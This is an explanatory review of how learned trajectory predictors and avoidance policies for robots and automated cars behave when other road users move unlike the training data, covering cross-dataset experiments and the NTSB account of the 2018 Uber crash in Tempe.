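# Learned collision avoidance when other agents behave unlike the training data

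## How a robot forecasts and avoids other agents

Learned collision avoidance is the use of machine learning to keep a moving robot or vehicle from hitting the people and machines around it. Self-driving cars, delivery robots, warehouse vehicles and drones all need some form of it. The system learns from examples of how others move, either recordings of real streets or simulated crowds. Researchers use the term "agent" for anything moving that the robot must avoid, such as a pedestrian, cyclist, car or aircraft, and they call the robot or vehicle itself the "ego agent".

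The training examples come from particular people in particular places. If a robot later meets agents who move differently, its learned component can fail even though the sensors, brakes and code all work as designed. This difference between the behaviour that produced the data and the behaviour the robot meets in operation is usually called distribution shift.

### One crossing pedestrian, two designs

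A delivery robot is rolling along a pavement at walking pace when a pedestrian comes out of a shop five metres ahead and starts to cross in front of it. The robot's camera and laser scanner measure the pedestrian's position several times a second, and the software has to compute the robot's speed and heading from those measurements.

In one common design, a trajectory predictor forecasts where other agents will go, and a separate planner steers the robot. The predictor, now usually a neural network, takes an agent's observed past positions and outputs its likely future positions. Engineers train it by feeding in the first part of each recorded track and adjusting the network until its output is close to the part that followed. *CoCoNav* (Guo, Ni and colleagues, 2026) describes a system of this kind that was run on a four-legged robot. Its predictor takes the last 8 observed positions of each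 pedestrian and predicts the next 12.

The planner in such systems is often model predictive control (MPC), which works in a loop. In the version that Lindemann, Cleaveland and colleagues (2023), in *Safe Planning in Dynamic Environments using Conformal Prediction*, set out, the loop runs like this:

1. The robot measures its own state and the position of every agent.
2. The predictor returns a forecast position for each agent at each of the next few time steps.
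3. An optimiser searches for the cheapest sequence of steering and acceleration commands, where cost might mean distance left to the goal. The robot's physics must allow the motion, and at every step the robot must keep clear of every forecast position.
4. The robot carries out the first command, throws away the rest and starts the loop again.

To keep clear of a pedestrian at a future step, the robot plans a position p that satisfies ‖p − ŷ‖ ≥ ε + C, where ŷ is the pedestrian's forecast position at that step, ε is the clearance the designer wants, and C is an extra margin in case the forecast is wrong. Lindemann and colleagues get C from conformal prediction, a statistical method that sizes the margin from the predictor's past errors. In their driving simulation, the car replanned twice a second and looked five seconds ahead.

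On the pavement, the predictor might put the pedestrian in the middle of the robot's path two seconds from now. The optimiser then returns a sequence of actions that slows the robot and steers it behind the pedestrian. Half a second later the pedestrian may have stopped, so the robot makes a new forecast and a new plan. Replanning corrects many errors this way, and a forecast can be badly wrong about the distant future without causing harm if it is corrected while the robot still has room to react.

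The other common design has no explicit plan. It uses an avoidance policy, a learned rule that maps the ego agent's observations directly to an action. Engineers usually train the policy by reinforcement learning. The policy acts repeatedly in a simulator, a reward scores the outcomes, and an algorithm adjusts the policy towards the actions that scored higher. Li, Guo and Li (2026), in *Risk-Sensitive Crowd Navigation with Adaptive Ellipsoidal Conformal Prediction*, trained one in a simulated square 12 metres across with 20 pedestrians. The policy chose a velocity every quarter of a second. It gained 10 points for reaching the goal, lost 20 for a collision, and lost a small amount for passing within 25 centimetres of someone. Running out of time scored zero. Training ran for 20 million steps, or about 58 days of simulated time. A pure avoidance policy receives only sensor measurements, but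 theirs also receives forecasts from a separate predictor, which makes it a hybrid of the two designs.

A robot with an avoidance policy would probably slow down for the same pedestrian, because slowing for people on similar paths earned more reward in the simulator. In a sense, the network's weights still contain a forecast, but an engineer can't extract it and compare it with what the pedestrian did a second later, as they can with a trajectory predictor's output.

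### The assumption both designs share

Write Y_t for the positions of all agents at time t, and Y = (Y_0, Y_1, …) for their whole trajectory. Lindemann and colleagues treat Y as a random draw from a distribution D, written Y ~ D. They need not know D, and it can have any shape at all. What they do need is for the same D to stand behind three sets of trajectories:

- the training data, from which the predictor learns;
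- the calibration data, which engineers hold out from training and use to measure how wrong the predictor tends to be;
- the trajectories that the robot meets in operation.

They also need the robot's own movements to leave D unchanged.

An avoidance policy learns from a simulated crowd instead of recordings. Training raises its average reward over episodes with that crowd, but this average doesn't show how the policy will perform in crowds the simulator never produces. If the simulated pedestrians step aside for the robot, their trajectories depend on what the robot does, so the rule by which pedestrians move has to stay the same from training to deployment, rather than the trajectories themselves.

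The assumption restricts the form of D very little, but it requires D to stay the same between training and testing. Hagenus, Mathiesen and colleagues (2024) say in their survey, *Robustness in trajectory prediction for autonomous vehicles*, that training and test data rarely come from the same distribution in practice.

A forecast can also fail without distribution shift. *Prediction of Social Dynamic Agents and Long-Tailed Learning Challenges* (Thuremella and Kunze, 2023) points out that most agents stand still or walk in a straight line, while a few open a car door or stop to talk to a friend. The common cases outnumber the rare ones in the training data, so a model learns them more easily. An agent that does something rare is still a draw from D, whereas distribution shift changes how likely each behavior is.

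### How the assumption fails

The most obvious failure occurs when a predictor is used on a different population from the one it was trained on. For example, a predictor trained on office workers in one city may be used in another city, outside a school, or on a path full of runners. Hagenus and colleagues note that driving datasets come mostly from the United States, Western Europe and East Asia, which biases systems towards conditions typical of those regions.

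D can also change over time in one place. *Trends in Motion Prediction Toward Deployable and Generalizable Autonomy* (Wang, Lavoie and colleagues, 2025) lists shifting driving norms, new regulations and varying traffic density among the changes a self-driving car will encounter after its training data were complete. D can also change within a single episode. In one of their tests, Li and colleagues raise the preferred speed of three quarters of the pedestrians from 0.8 to 1.8 times the normal value partway through an episode.

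Agents may also react to the robot. The pedestrian outside the shop may see the delivery robot and stop, or wave it on. A child may walk straight up to it. Lindemann and colleagues argue that a car that drives conservatively will hardly change what pedestrians do, so D approximately holds, but they concede that a robot that comes too close to someone may change D. Newer or broader recordings help less with this interaction-induced shift than with a new city or traffic rule, because each change to the robot's planner can change how people respond to it and make the recordings outdated again.

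Each trajectory consists of a part the robot has already observed, X, and a part still to come, Z. Their joint distribution is P(X, Z) = P(X) · P(Z | X), which separates how often each situation arises, P(X), from what people do once they are in it, P(Z | X).

Statisticians call a change in P(X) alone covariate shift and a change in P(Z | X) concept shift. If the delivery robot moves from a quiet suburb to a station forecourt, dense crowds become common, but the shift is only in P(X) if a person in any given spot still behaves as before. The predictor has few examples of such crowds, but those examples are still accurate. P(Z | X) changes if a new law gives pedestrians priority and people who used to wait at the kerb now walk straight out. They approach the kerb just as they did before, so more of the old data would only make the predictor more confident in the wrong answer.

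Whether a difference from the training data counts as a change in behaviour or a change in situations depends on the predictor's input. An adult and a child may follow identical tracks up to the kerb and then move differently. A street with more children is therefore a change in behaviour for a predictor that gets only positions, but a change in situations for one that also gets camera images, since the children are visible in X. Experiments often mix the two kinds of change. In the crossing-flow test of Li and colleagues, 11 or 12 pedestrians cut across the robot's route, a layout not set up in training, and they walk at 1.75 to 1.85 metres per second, whereas normal training speeds were around 1 metre per second. If collisions increase in such a test, we can't tell from that result alone whether the layout or the speed caused the increase.

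### The usual simulated pedestrians

Recording real crowds is expensive and training robots among them is dangerous, so much of the research uses simulated crowds. The simulated people usually move according to one of two hand-written rules.

For each pair of agents, optimal reciprocal collision avoidance (ORCA) finds the smallest change in relative velocity that prevents a collision within a set time, and assigns half of that change to each agent. Each agent then chooses the velocity closest to its preferred one, among those that meet its share of the change for every neighbour. If two walkers on a collision course need 0.4 metres per second of sideways relative speed to miss each other, each moves aside at 0.2 metres per second. A policy trained among ORCA pedestrians therefore encounters people who reliably do their half, provided the simulator lets them detect the robot, whereas a pedestrian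 absorbed in a phone does nothing to avoid it.

The social force model is older and computes accelerations. *Social force model for pedestrian dynamics* (Helbing and Molnár, 1995) describes a walker as if forces acted on them. One force pulls the walker's velocity back towards the desired speed and direction, with a relaxation time of half a second in the simulations. Others push the walker away from people and walls, and fade exponentially over a few tens of centimetres. The model can also include attraction towards friends or shop windows, though the simulations left it out. Anything outside the walker's 200-degree field of view has half the effect. Under these forces, the simulated crowds formed lanes by walking direction, and two groups that met at a narrow door took turns to pass, as real crowds do.

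A simulated crowd can be realistic without varied individuals, however. Helbing and Molnár drew their pedestrians' desired speeds from a bell curve with a mean of 1.34 metres per second and a standard deviation of 0.26. A jogger moving at 3 metres per second is more than six standard deviations above that mean, so a simulator with those settings would almost never produce one, even in a long training run.

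Simulation also makes it easy to satisfy the shared assumption without noticing. For one experiment, Lindemann and colleagues generated 4,500 trajectories of three ORCA pedestrians and used 2,000 for training, 2,000 for calibration and 500 for testing. D stayed the same by construction, because all the trajectories came from one simulator and the pedestrians around the robot replayed test trajectories, so they could not react to it. The experiment fairly tests the method under its own assumption, but it gives no evidence about whether D stays the same on a street.

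### Forecast error and collisions

The standard measures of a trajectory predictor are distances. If y_t is an agent's true position at step t and ŷ_t the forecast, then over T steps:

- average displacement error (ADE) = (1/T) Σ ‖y_t − ŷ_t‖, the mean distance between forecast and truth;
- final displacement error (FDE) = ‖y_T − ŷ_T‖, the distance at the last step only;
- miss rate = the share of forecasts whose final error exceeds a chosen threshold.

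Many predictors return several possible futures, and researchers often score only the one closest to what happened. In *Human Trajectory Forecasting in Crowds*, Kothari, Kreiss and Alahi (2020) recommend allowing 3 predictions rather than 20, because a model that spreads 20 predictions evenly can get a low error without using any information about the scene.

Collision rate means different things in different papers. In work on predictors, it is usually the share of forecast paths that run into another agent's forecast path. *Social LSTM with Dynamic Occupancy Modeling for Realistic Pedestrian Trajectory Prediction* (2025), for example, treats each person as a circle and counts any overlap as a collision. Kothari and colleagues add a variant that checks the forecast path against the neighbours' true paths. In work on navigation, such as that of Guo and colleagues, collision rate is the share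 of episodes in which the robot comes close enough to somebody to count as hitting them. Only the navigation version measures a robot's collisions, while the predictor versions measure whether forecasts are plausible. Equally accurate forecasts can also differ in plausibility. In a comparison on synthetic data by Kothari and colleagues, three models had identical errors of 0.27 metres ADE and 0.52 metres FDE, but 6.4, 8.1 and 11.7 percent of their forecasts contained a collision.

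A larger forecast error does not necessarily lead to a collision, most obviously because the direction of the error matters. If the forecast places the crossing pedestrian a metre too far along the pavement, still well inside the robot's path, the robot slows down anyway. If it places them a metre too far across, already out of the way, the robot may drive into them. Both forecasts have the same average displacement error (ADE). In *Injecting Planning-Awareness into Prediction and Detection Evaluation*, Ivanovic and Pavone (2021) constructed a head-on encounter with two forecasts of equal error, one that veered into the vehicle's path and one that veered away. They calculated how sensitive the cost of the vehicle's plan was to each forecast, and got 0.90 for the one that veered in and 0.21 for the other.

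The proposed remedy weights forecast errors by how sensitive the robot's plan is to the other agent. In this example, though, the weighting adds a penalty only when a forecast makes the plan more sensitive to that agent than the true path would. It therefore penalizes the forecast that veers toward the robot, which would cause a needless swerve, more than the one that veers away, which could hide a real threat. That seems backwards for collision avoidance.

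Tran, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *What Truly Matters in Trajectory Prediction for Autonomous Driving?*, tested the link between error and driving more directly. They ran eight predictors in a simulated car, with two different planners, and gave the driving a combined score for safety, efficiency and comfort. ADE on a fixed dataset had no significant correlation with that score, and with one planner larger errors tended to accompany better driving. When they instead measured the error while the car was driving on each predictor's own forecasts, it correlated closely with driving performance. This change accounted for 77 percent of the original discrepancy with one planner and 70 percent with the other. They explain that forecasts change how the car drives, which changes how everyone else moves, and a fixed recording doesn't capture these effects.

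Computing time also mattered. When the more sophisticated planner had to run in real time, the predictor that scored best of the eight was the one that assumes everyone keeps walking or driving at their current velocity, which takes a thousandth of a second to compute. The study suggests that forecast error on recorded data is a poor proxy for collisions. It does not show that the two are unrelated, because it tested only eight predictors and its score combines safety with comfort and speed.

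## Trajectory predictors on unfamiliar road users and pedestrians

Forecast error is a poor proxy for collisions, but it shows whether a predictor still works on people unlike those in its training data. Most tests on unfamiliar road users report this error, and it rises, sometimes to several times its usual value. It is harder to establish how much of the rise is due to the people.

### Why a predictor fails on a new population

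Suppose that 100 cars approach a junction in the same way. 95 drive straight on and 5 turn left, and a few seconds later each turning car is 20 metres from where it would have been had it gone straight. A predictor that returns only one forecast, and is trained to minimise the average distance between forecast and truth, does best by always forecasting "straight on". Its error is zero for 95 cars and 20 metres for the other 5, an average of 1 metre. At a junction where half the cars turn, the same predictor's average error is 10 metres.

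Real driving data have a similar but less extreme skew. *UniTraj* (Feng, Bahari and colleagues, 2024) found that 54 to 68 percent of vehicle trajectories in three large datasets were straight and very few were U-turns. It scored predictors by the final error, in metres, of the best of six forecasts, plus a penalty of at most 1 if the predictor gave that forecast a low probability. A predictor called MTR, trained on the smallest dataset, scored 2.58 on straight paths, about 4.8 on left and right turns and 8.13 on U-turns to the right. Most of this gap seems to have come from a shortage of examples rather than from U-turns being harder to predict, because adding the two larger datasets to the training data lowered the score for those U-turns to 2.98 but the score for straight paths only to 2.31.

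A predictor that returns several forecasts could cover a turn with one of them. But if training penalises every forecast for its distance from the one path the car took, they all have the same best answer and become nearly identical, which researchers call mode collapse. A common countermeasure is to correct only the closest forecast, so that the others can cover other manoeuvres. This works for manoeuvres with plenty of examples. Rare manoeuvres produce few corrections, so all the forecasts may still show the car driving straight on, only at different speeds.

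A predictor can also make correct forecasts from the wrong cues. *On complementing end-to-end human behavior predictors with planning* (Sun, Jia and Dragan, 2021) gives the example of a car slowing down for a stop sign. Predicting this from the car's brake lights is easier to learn than predicting it from the stop sign, and it gives the right answer in most examples. In one of the paper's tests, a network was trained on cars that all left a roundabout by the same exit. When the cars were bound for other exits, it sometimes forecast sharp turns towards the exit used in training, even though its input included each car's route.

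Local habits can act as shortcuts in the same way. Where everybody drives on the right, "keep right" and "keep to the legal side" fit the data equally well, and the difference only matters once the predictor is used somewhere like Singapore, where people drive on the left. Map conventions can also act as shortcuts. For example, the Argoverse 2 dataset labels the lanes inside junctions, but Waymo's dataset does not. A predictor that has learned to associate the label with slowing down would lose that cue on Waymo's maps.

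Navarro, Ortega-Kral and colleagues (2026), in *ControlledShifts*, found signs that trajectory predictors depend on irrelevant cues. They took the scenes with the most agents that human annotators had judged irrelevant to the ego agent's behaviour, and deleted those agents. This should not have affected the forecasts for the ego agent, but the average error was about 20 percent higher than on ordinary scenes. Some of the difference may be because the test scenes were busier than the training scenes even before the deletions.

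### Why stated confidence can stay high

Many predictors attach a probability to each forecast. These probabilities may not become less certain in an unfamiliar place, as they should, because they come from the same network as the forecasts and training corrects them only for situations in the training data. They also usually have to add up to 100 percent, even when every forecast is wrong.

Lu, Zhan and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Generalizable and Interpretable Motion Prediction*, trace the overconfidence to how engineers fit these models. Training normally produces a single set of weights, the one that makes the training data most likely. Other sets may fit the data almost as well but give quite different forecasts on a new road, and the predictor's probabilities don't account for them.

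In Navarro and colleagues' results, the probabilities from a predictor called AutoBot seem to contain no information. They report the final error of the best of six forecasts, and that error plus (1 − p)², where p is the probability the predictor gave to that forecast. AutoBot's two scores differ by 0.69 in every test, on familiar and unfamiliar scenes alike, even where its error rose by more than a third. The difference would be the same if AutoBot gave each of its six forecasts a probability of one sixth, since (5/6)² ≈ 0.69.

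One way to account for the other possible weights is to train an ensemble, meaning several copies of a predictor that start from different random points. If the copies disagree, the situation is probably unfamiliar. Sun and colleagues tried this with five copies and found that the copies often made the same wrong forecast, perhaps because the training algorithm tends to lead them all to similar solutions. The result also depended heavily on how the researchers measured disagreement.

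Shao, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *How Does Traffic Environment Quantitatively Affect the Autonomous Driving Prediction?*, trained an ensemble of five predictors at each of six intersections, tested them at all six, and found that disagreement was higher where error was higher. This is compatible with Sun and colleagues' finding, because Shao and colleagues compared averages over whole intersections, while Sun and colleagues tested whether disagreement identifies individual bad forecasts. Disagreement can track error on average and still miss many of the cases in which a robot needs a warning. Other signals exist, such as the one in *Forecasting the Past* (De Vita, Wiederer and Belagiannis, 2026), which was tested on turns and high speeds deliberately left out of training.

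### Tests across datasets

The most direct test is to train a predictor on one dataset and run it on another. Feng and colleagues did this with nuScenes, recorded in the United States and Singapore, and with Argoverse 2 and the Waymo Open Motion Dataset, both from the United States. They converted all three to one format, with 2 seconds of observed motion, 6 seconds to forecast, the same agent features and the same spacing between map points. They then trained three predictors on each dataset. The table gives the scores for one of them, MTR, on the same measure as above, where lower is better.

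| Training data | Trajectories | Tested on nuScenes | Tested on Argoverse 2 | Tested on Waymo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| nuScenes | 32,000 | 2.86 | 4.50 | 7.38 |
| Argoverse 2 | 180,000 | 3.72 | 2.08 | 4.68 |
| Waymo | 1,800,000 | 3.10 | 3.63 | 2.13 |
| All three | 2,012,000 | 2.27 | 1.99 | 2.13 |

Feng and colleagues found that all three predictors did worse on a dataset when trained on another dataset than when trained on that one. The losses ranged from 8 percent, when training on Waymo and testing on nuScenes, to a score three and a half times as high (higher is worse), when training on nuScenes and testing on Waymo. Predictors trained on Waymo's data did best on the other datasets. The size of Waymo's dataset is only part of the reason, because the datasets ranked in the same order when the researchers cut every training set to 30,000 trajectories. Waymo's data contain about twice the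 share of turns found in the other two datasets.

Yao, Goehring and Reichardt (2025), in *Beyond In-Distribution Performance*, seem to find the opposite. They trained three types of predictor on Argoverse 2 and tested them on Waymo data, then did the reverse. They expected the larger Waymo dataset to produce more robust predictors. Instead, the average displacement error of their own predictor's single best guess fell by 2 centimetres when the predictor moved from Argoverse 2 to Waymo, and rose by 64 centimetres, or 78 percent, when it moved from Waymo to Argoverse 2.

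However, these figures compare each predictor with its own score on the dataset it was trained on, and nearly all the predictors had lower errors on the Waymo scenes. Comparing each predictor with one of the same type trained on the target dataset gives a different picture. On Waymo scenes, the version trained on Argoverse 2 had an error of 1.14 metres, against 0.82 for the version trained on Waymo, which is 39 percent worse. On Argoverse 2 scenes, the version trained on Waymo had an error of 1.46 metres against 1.16, which is 26 percent worse. By that comparison, training on Waymo transfers better here too. Probably more important, both moves made the forecasts substantially worse, and the move to Waymo looked harmless only because the Waymo scenes were easier to predict.

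In the largest comparison so far, *Unveiling Transferability in Trajectory Prediction via Latent Scene Embeddings*, Westny, Axelsson and colleagues (2026) trained a predictor on each of 24 datasets of pedestrians, city traffic and motorways, and tested it on the other 23. They wanted to know whether they could tell in advance which of the 552 training and test pairs would work well.

To find out, they trained a separate network on all the datasets to compress each scene into 32 numbers, and summarised each dataset as a Gaussian distribution over those numbers. They then used the Kullback–Leibler divergence to measure how badly the training dataset's distribution covers the test dataset's. The divergence isn't symmetric. It is 358 with Waymo as the training set and nuScenes as the test set, and 36,602 with the two swapped, which fits the lopsided scores in the table above.

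Across the 552 pairs, the rank correlation between divergence and forecast error was 0.81, compared with 0.62 for a comparison of average speeds. Some of that correlation may arise only because certain datasets, such as those with fast traffic, produce large errors whatever the training data. A second test avoids this problem by choosing among training sets for a fixed target. The training set with the lowest divergence was among the three best choices for 83 percent of targets, while the largest was among them for only 21 percent.

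The divergence between recordings of pedestrians and recordings of vehicles is very large, yet several predictors trained on vehicles had surprisingly low errors on pedestrians. Westny and colleagues warn against drawing strong conclusions from this. Someone walking at 1.3 metres per second covers only about 4 metres in the 3-second forecast, and the score counts only the best of six attempts. Errors of many metres are therefore unlikely, but an error of half a metre can still cause a robot on a pavement to hit someone.

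### How much is due to sensors and maps

Datasets differ in their sensors, sensor noise, map detail and rules for selecting scenes, as well as in the people they record. A predictor might therefore fail on a new dataset even if everyone in it behaved exactly like the people in the training data.

Sun and colleagues found that sensing noise alone increased a predictor's error more than new exits or new maps did. When they added random noise to the positions the predictor observes and left the roads and drivers unchanged, its ADE rose from 0.36 to 7.09 metres.

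Converting datasets to a common format removes some of these differences but can create new ones. Predictors normally observe 1.1 seconds of motion in Waymo's scenes. Yao and colleagues extended this to 5 seconds to match Argoverse 2, and they suspect that the braking or turning that made a scene interesting now often falls in the observed part. The remaining motion would then be easier to predict, which would explain why the Waymo scenes looked easy. They note that Waymo's less noisy recordings could also explain this, and they could not separate the two explanations.

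A better control keeps the sensors and data format fixed and changes only the place. Feng and colleagues did this by training AutoBot on 10,000 samples from each of three cities in the nuPlan dataset. The version trained in Pittsburgh scored 2.4 in Pittsburgh, 2.7 in Boston and 3.5 in Singapore, where lower is better. The version trained in Singapore scored 2.1 in Singapore and 4.9 in Pittsburgh. Singapore's left-hand driving probably explains part of the difference, but not all of it, because the version trained in Boston did worse in Pittsburgh (4.1) than in Singapore (3.4).

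Testing a predictor in a city it wasn't trained in raised the score by 23 to 104 percent compared with a predictor trained in that city. In the test with 30,000 trajectories per dataset, which also used AutoBot, switching datasets raised the score by 31 to 114 percent. The ranges are similar, so differences in sensors and formats are unlikely to be the main cause of the cross-dataset losses. The comparison is rough because the city predictors had a third of the training data, which may make them more dependent on local peculiarities, and because cities differ in roads as well as drivers.

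Navarro and colleagues used only Waymo's data, splitting about 45,000 scenes so that the test set contained an extreme of one property, such as unusual road layouts or a high level of risk to the ego agent. Error rose by 9 to 20 percent on average between familiar and held-out scenes, depending on the property, and by less than 1 percent when they split the scenes at random. These increases are much smaller than most of those between datasets or cities. Sensor differences don't necessarily explain the gap, because an unusual scene from Waymo's own streets is still a fairly mild change compared with a new country.

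Together, these tests suggest that much of the loss would remain even if every dataset came from the same sensors. None of them separates behaviour from road layout, so the share due to how people move is still unknown.

### Errors by type of behaviour

Another approach is to sort scenes by what the road users are doing. In *SafeShift*, Stoler, Navarro and colleagues (2023) looked for near misses in Waymo's recordings. Many are hard to spot because somebody braked or swerved early enough. To find them, the researchers calculated what would have happened if each road user had continued along their lane at constant speed, as a distracted driver might. They gave each scene a risk score based on both the recorded and the hypothetical motion, trained predictors on the lower-scoring 80 percent, and tested them on the top 20 percent.

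MTR's average displacement error (ADE) rose only slightly, from 0.72 metres on familiar scenes to 0.74 metres on the risky ones. But the average number of collisions between each forecast and the paths other road users actually took rose from 0.044 to 0.100.

It is less clear that unfamiliarity caused the extra collisions. The recorded tracks also collided more by this measure, 0.017 times per track instead of 0.005, so these were tighter situations where a small error is enough for an overlap. Weighting MTR's two rates by the share of scenes gives about 0.055. When MTR trained on a random mixture that included risky scenes, its rate was slightly higher, at about 0.06. This check is rough because the published rates are averages over vehicles, pedestrians and cyclists, but it suggests that the predictor did badly on near misses mainly because they are hard, and that including some in the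 training data would not have helped much.

In a doctoral talk at the CMU Robotics Institute, Erica Weng described a related weakness in pedestrian predictors. Weng's team sorted trajectories into categories and built a simulator to generate examples of each. The best learned predictors did much worse in some categories than in others. They also forecast pedestrians walking into each other, which the social force model mostly prevents. The team suggested that this happens because real recordings contain few examples of people actively avoiding a collision and because the networks have no built-in mechanism for doing so.

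At a signalised intersection in China, Shao and colleagues found larger forecast errors for vehicles that ran a red or yellow light than for those that obeyed the signals. The sensors, map and location were the same for both groups, so this difference reflects behaviour more directly than most of the results above, though vehicles that run lights may also be moving faster.

In the extreme case of deliberately hostile driving, researchers have simulated road users who move so as to mislead a predictor. Stoler and colleagues summarise the resulting forecasts as often lacking basic social awareness and collision avoidance. The size of the error is hard to interpret because, as Navarro and colleagues point out, the simulated driver may move in ways that no real driver would. A large error would then reflect an implausible test more than a weak predictor. These results are better read as a sign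 that bad cases exist than as an estimate of how often or how badly predictors fail on real roads.

### More varied training data

One remedy is to collect data from more places. In the table above, training on all three datasets improved MTR's score from 2.86 to 2.27 on nuScenes and from 2.08 to 1.99 on Argoverse 2, but left it unchanged on Waymo. AutoBot, which has about a fortieth as many parameters, improved only on nuScenes, so a small network may be unable to use the extra variety.

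The extra data helped little with the most surprising trajectories. Feng and colleagues rated difficulty by how far a car ended up from the position given by a simple extrapolation of its motion. For cars 30 to 50 metres off, training on the combined data cut MTR's score on nuScenes from 4.52 to 2.97. For cars 50 to 100 metres off, the score fell only from 4.25 to 4.20.

The combined training set included data from every dataset used for testing. The experiment therefore shows that one predictor can learn several places at once, which is useful to a company that knows where its vehicles will operate. It doesn't show how well the predictor would work in a place that none of the datasets covers.

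Engineers can instead retrain an existing predictor on data from the new place, but this tends to erase some of what it learned before. Westny and colleagues tested this on 20 pairs of datasets and found that forgetting was generally worse when the datasets in a pair differed more. A vehicle that has to work in both places would need a predictor trained on data from both.

Stoler and colleagues changed the training objective instead. They gave risky road users more weight, added the risk score to the network's input, and rewarded the predictor for ranking collision-free forecasts first. MTR's collisions per forecast on the risky scenes fell from 0.100 to 0.086, but its ADE rose from 0.74 to 0.89 metres. With the same changes, an older, less accurate predictor had 6 percent fewer collisions and a lower ADE.

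### Simpler representations

A predictor that can output any path can also reproduce the noise and quirks of its training data. Yao and colleagues restricted theirs by representing all motion and road geometry as polynomials, which are smooth curves defined by a few coefficients. Their model has about 345,000 parameters, compared with 7.6 million for QCNet, the strongest competitor, which uses sequences of individual points.

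The restriction reduces accuracy on familiar data. When the polynomial predictor was trained and tested on Argoverse 2, its single best guess had an ADE 29 percent higher than QCNet's. On Waymo data the two were equal by that measure, but QCNet was better when each could make six guesses.

The final error of the best of six predictions rose by 49 percent for the polynomial predictor and 74 percent for QCNet when they moved from Waymo to Argoverse 2. The polynomial predictor had started from a higher error, however, so the two finished almost level, at 1.20 and 1.21 metres. Its lead was larger on average displacement error (ADE), at 0.61 metres against 0.70. QCNet was at a disadvantage because memory limits restricted its input to the 50 agents and 80 map elements nearest to the vehicle. Simpler representations seem to make a predictor degrade less, but in this test they made it only slightly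 more accurate on the unfamiliar dataset.

### Planning-based prediction

A planning-based predictor assumes that people move to get somewhere. It assigns each possible path a penalty and forecasts the path with the lowest one. Sun and colleagues' version penalizes departing from the speed limit, accelerating hard, coming close to other vehicles and ending far from the driver's goal. Training sets only the relative weights of such penalties, choosing those that make the recorded drivers' choices look most sensible. This leaves very little room for the predictor to learn shortcuts. For example, it can forecast that a car will stop at a stop sign without using brake lights, because driving through would carry a high penalty.

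They compared it with a conventional neural network on recorded traffic. Each predictor observed 10 time steps and forecast the next 30. The table shows the average displacement error (ADE) in metres, first on familiar data and then after the change.

| Change | Neural network | Planning-based predictor |
|---|---|---|
| New roundabout exits | 0.53 → 2.96 | 0.72 → 0.80 |
| New maps | 0.37 → 1.69 | 0.82 → 1.06 |
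| Noise in observed positions | 0.36 → 7.09 | 0.82 → 1.04 |

The planning-based predictor was 1.4 to 2.3 times less accurate on familiar data, but its accuracy varied far less under all three changes. Its failures had different causes. It followed the route it was given even when the annotation was wrong, and it sometimes produced unnatural motion because the cost function left out something drivers care about.

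The comparison used simple predictors from 2021, and current networks would probably improve the results on both sides of the arrows. Both predictors also received each car's route, including its exit. The route is often the hardest thing to forecast on a real road, and a planning-based predictor with the wrong goal will predict a path to the wrong place with high confidence.

A more basic limitation is that the three tests changed the roads and the sensor readings, but none was designed to change what drivers want. The method is steady because it assumes that people make progress, keep their distance and stop at stop signs, and these assumptions hold on any road. It would do well with ordinary drivers in an unfamiliar city. But someone who runs a red light violates those assumptions, and there is little reason to expect a planning-based forecast of that driver to be better than a learned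 one.

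## Road crashes involving a wrong forecast of another road user

Official records show that wrong forecasts sometimes cause crashes on real roads, which forecast errors on recorded data cannot establish. The records rarely contain enough detail to explain why the forecast was wrong.

Before an automated car can forecast where an object will go, it has to detect the object, classify it as a car, pedestrian or bicycle, and track its movement. A mistake in any of these steps can make the forecast wrong even if the predictor works as designed.

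The records come from two US agencies. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates accidents itself. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which regulates road safety, publishes recall reports that companies write about their own products. A robotaxi recall is usually a software update, and in the three robotaxi cases described first, the company had installed the update before filing the report.

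### Uber in Tempe, 2018

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car struck and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, away from any crosswalk. The car was driving itself at about 44 mph, or 20 metres per second, with an operator in the driver's seat. The NTSB reconstructed the crash in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

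Uber's software gave each object a typical goal for its class and combined this with the object's past positions. A vehicle in a traffic lane, for example, had the goal of continuing along the lane. Some of the other rules turned out badly:

- When an object's classification changed, the software ignored its past positions and started again.
- An object of unknown type had no goal, and the software treated it as stationary.
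- A pedestrian away from a crosswalk had no goal either. The software could still forecast a crossing from the person's speed, but only while it kept classifying them as a pedestrian.

The radar detected the woman 5.6 seconds before impact, when she was about 107 metres away. The software never classified her as a pedestrian.

| Seconds before impact | Classification | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None; not in the car's path |
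| 5.2 | Unknown | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Moving along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Vehicle and unknown, alternating | Next lane and stationary, alternating |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Moving along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown | Stationary, partly in the car's path |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | Fully in the car's path |

With 1.5 seconds left, the software planned to steer around her, but 0.3 seconds later that was no longer possible. It then suppressed braking for one second, a delay Uber had added to prevent hard braking for false alarms. The software was also designed not to brake hard if braking could no longer prevent the collision, so it sounded an alert and planned a gradual slowdown. The car hit her at 39 mph.

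An earlier correct forecast could have prevented the collision. The software limited braking to 7 metres per second squared and limited how quickly the braking could build up. Within those limits, the car needed about 42 metres to stop, according to a rough calculation from the NTSB's figures that ignores any delay in computing or braking. It was about 50 metres from the point of impact when the software first classified the woman as a bicycle, but only about 22 metres away when the software forecast a collision.

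The software therefore detected her, but its classification, tracking and forecasting failed together. Correct classification would have helped only if it had lasted long enough for the software to use her speed. The NTSB described the forecasting method without saying whether Uber had trained any part of it on data.

Uber's cars had driven this route about 50,000 times, and operators told investigators that they routinely encountered jaywalkers while the cars drove themselves. More recordings would not have fixed the problem, because the software did not include crossing there as a possible goal for a pedestrian. Planning-based predictors can also fail when they leave out a road user's actual goal.

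Uber later changed the software to include crossing away from a crosswalk among a pedestrian's possible goals and to keep an object's past positions when its classification changed. It also removed the one-second delay. In Uber's simulation of the crash, the new software began braking more than 4 seconds before the original impact and avoided the woman. This is weak evidence of how it would handle other surprises, because Uber made the changes with this crash in mind.

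The crash might have been avoided even without better forecasting. Uber had switched off Volvo's built-in emergency braking. Volvo simulated 20 variations of the woman's movement, assuming ideal sensors, and its system avoided her in 17 of them and slowed the car to under 10 mph in the other three. The NTSB gave the probable cause as the operator's failure to watch the road because she was distracted by her phone, and it attributed several contributing factors to Uber's poor safety culture.

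### Cruise in San Francisco, 2023

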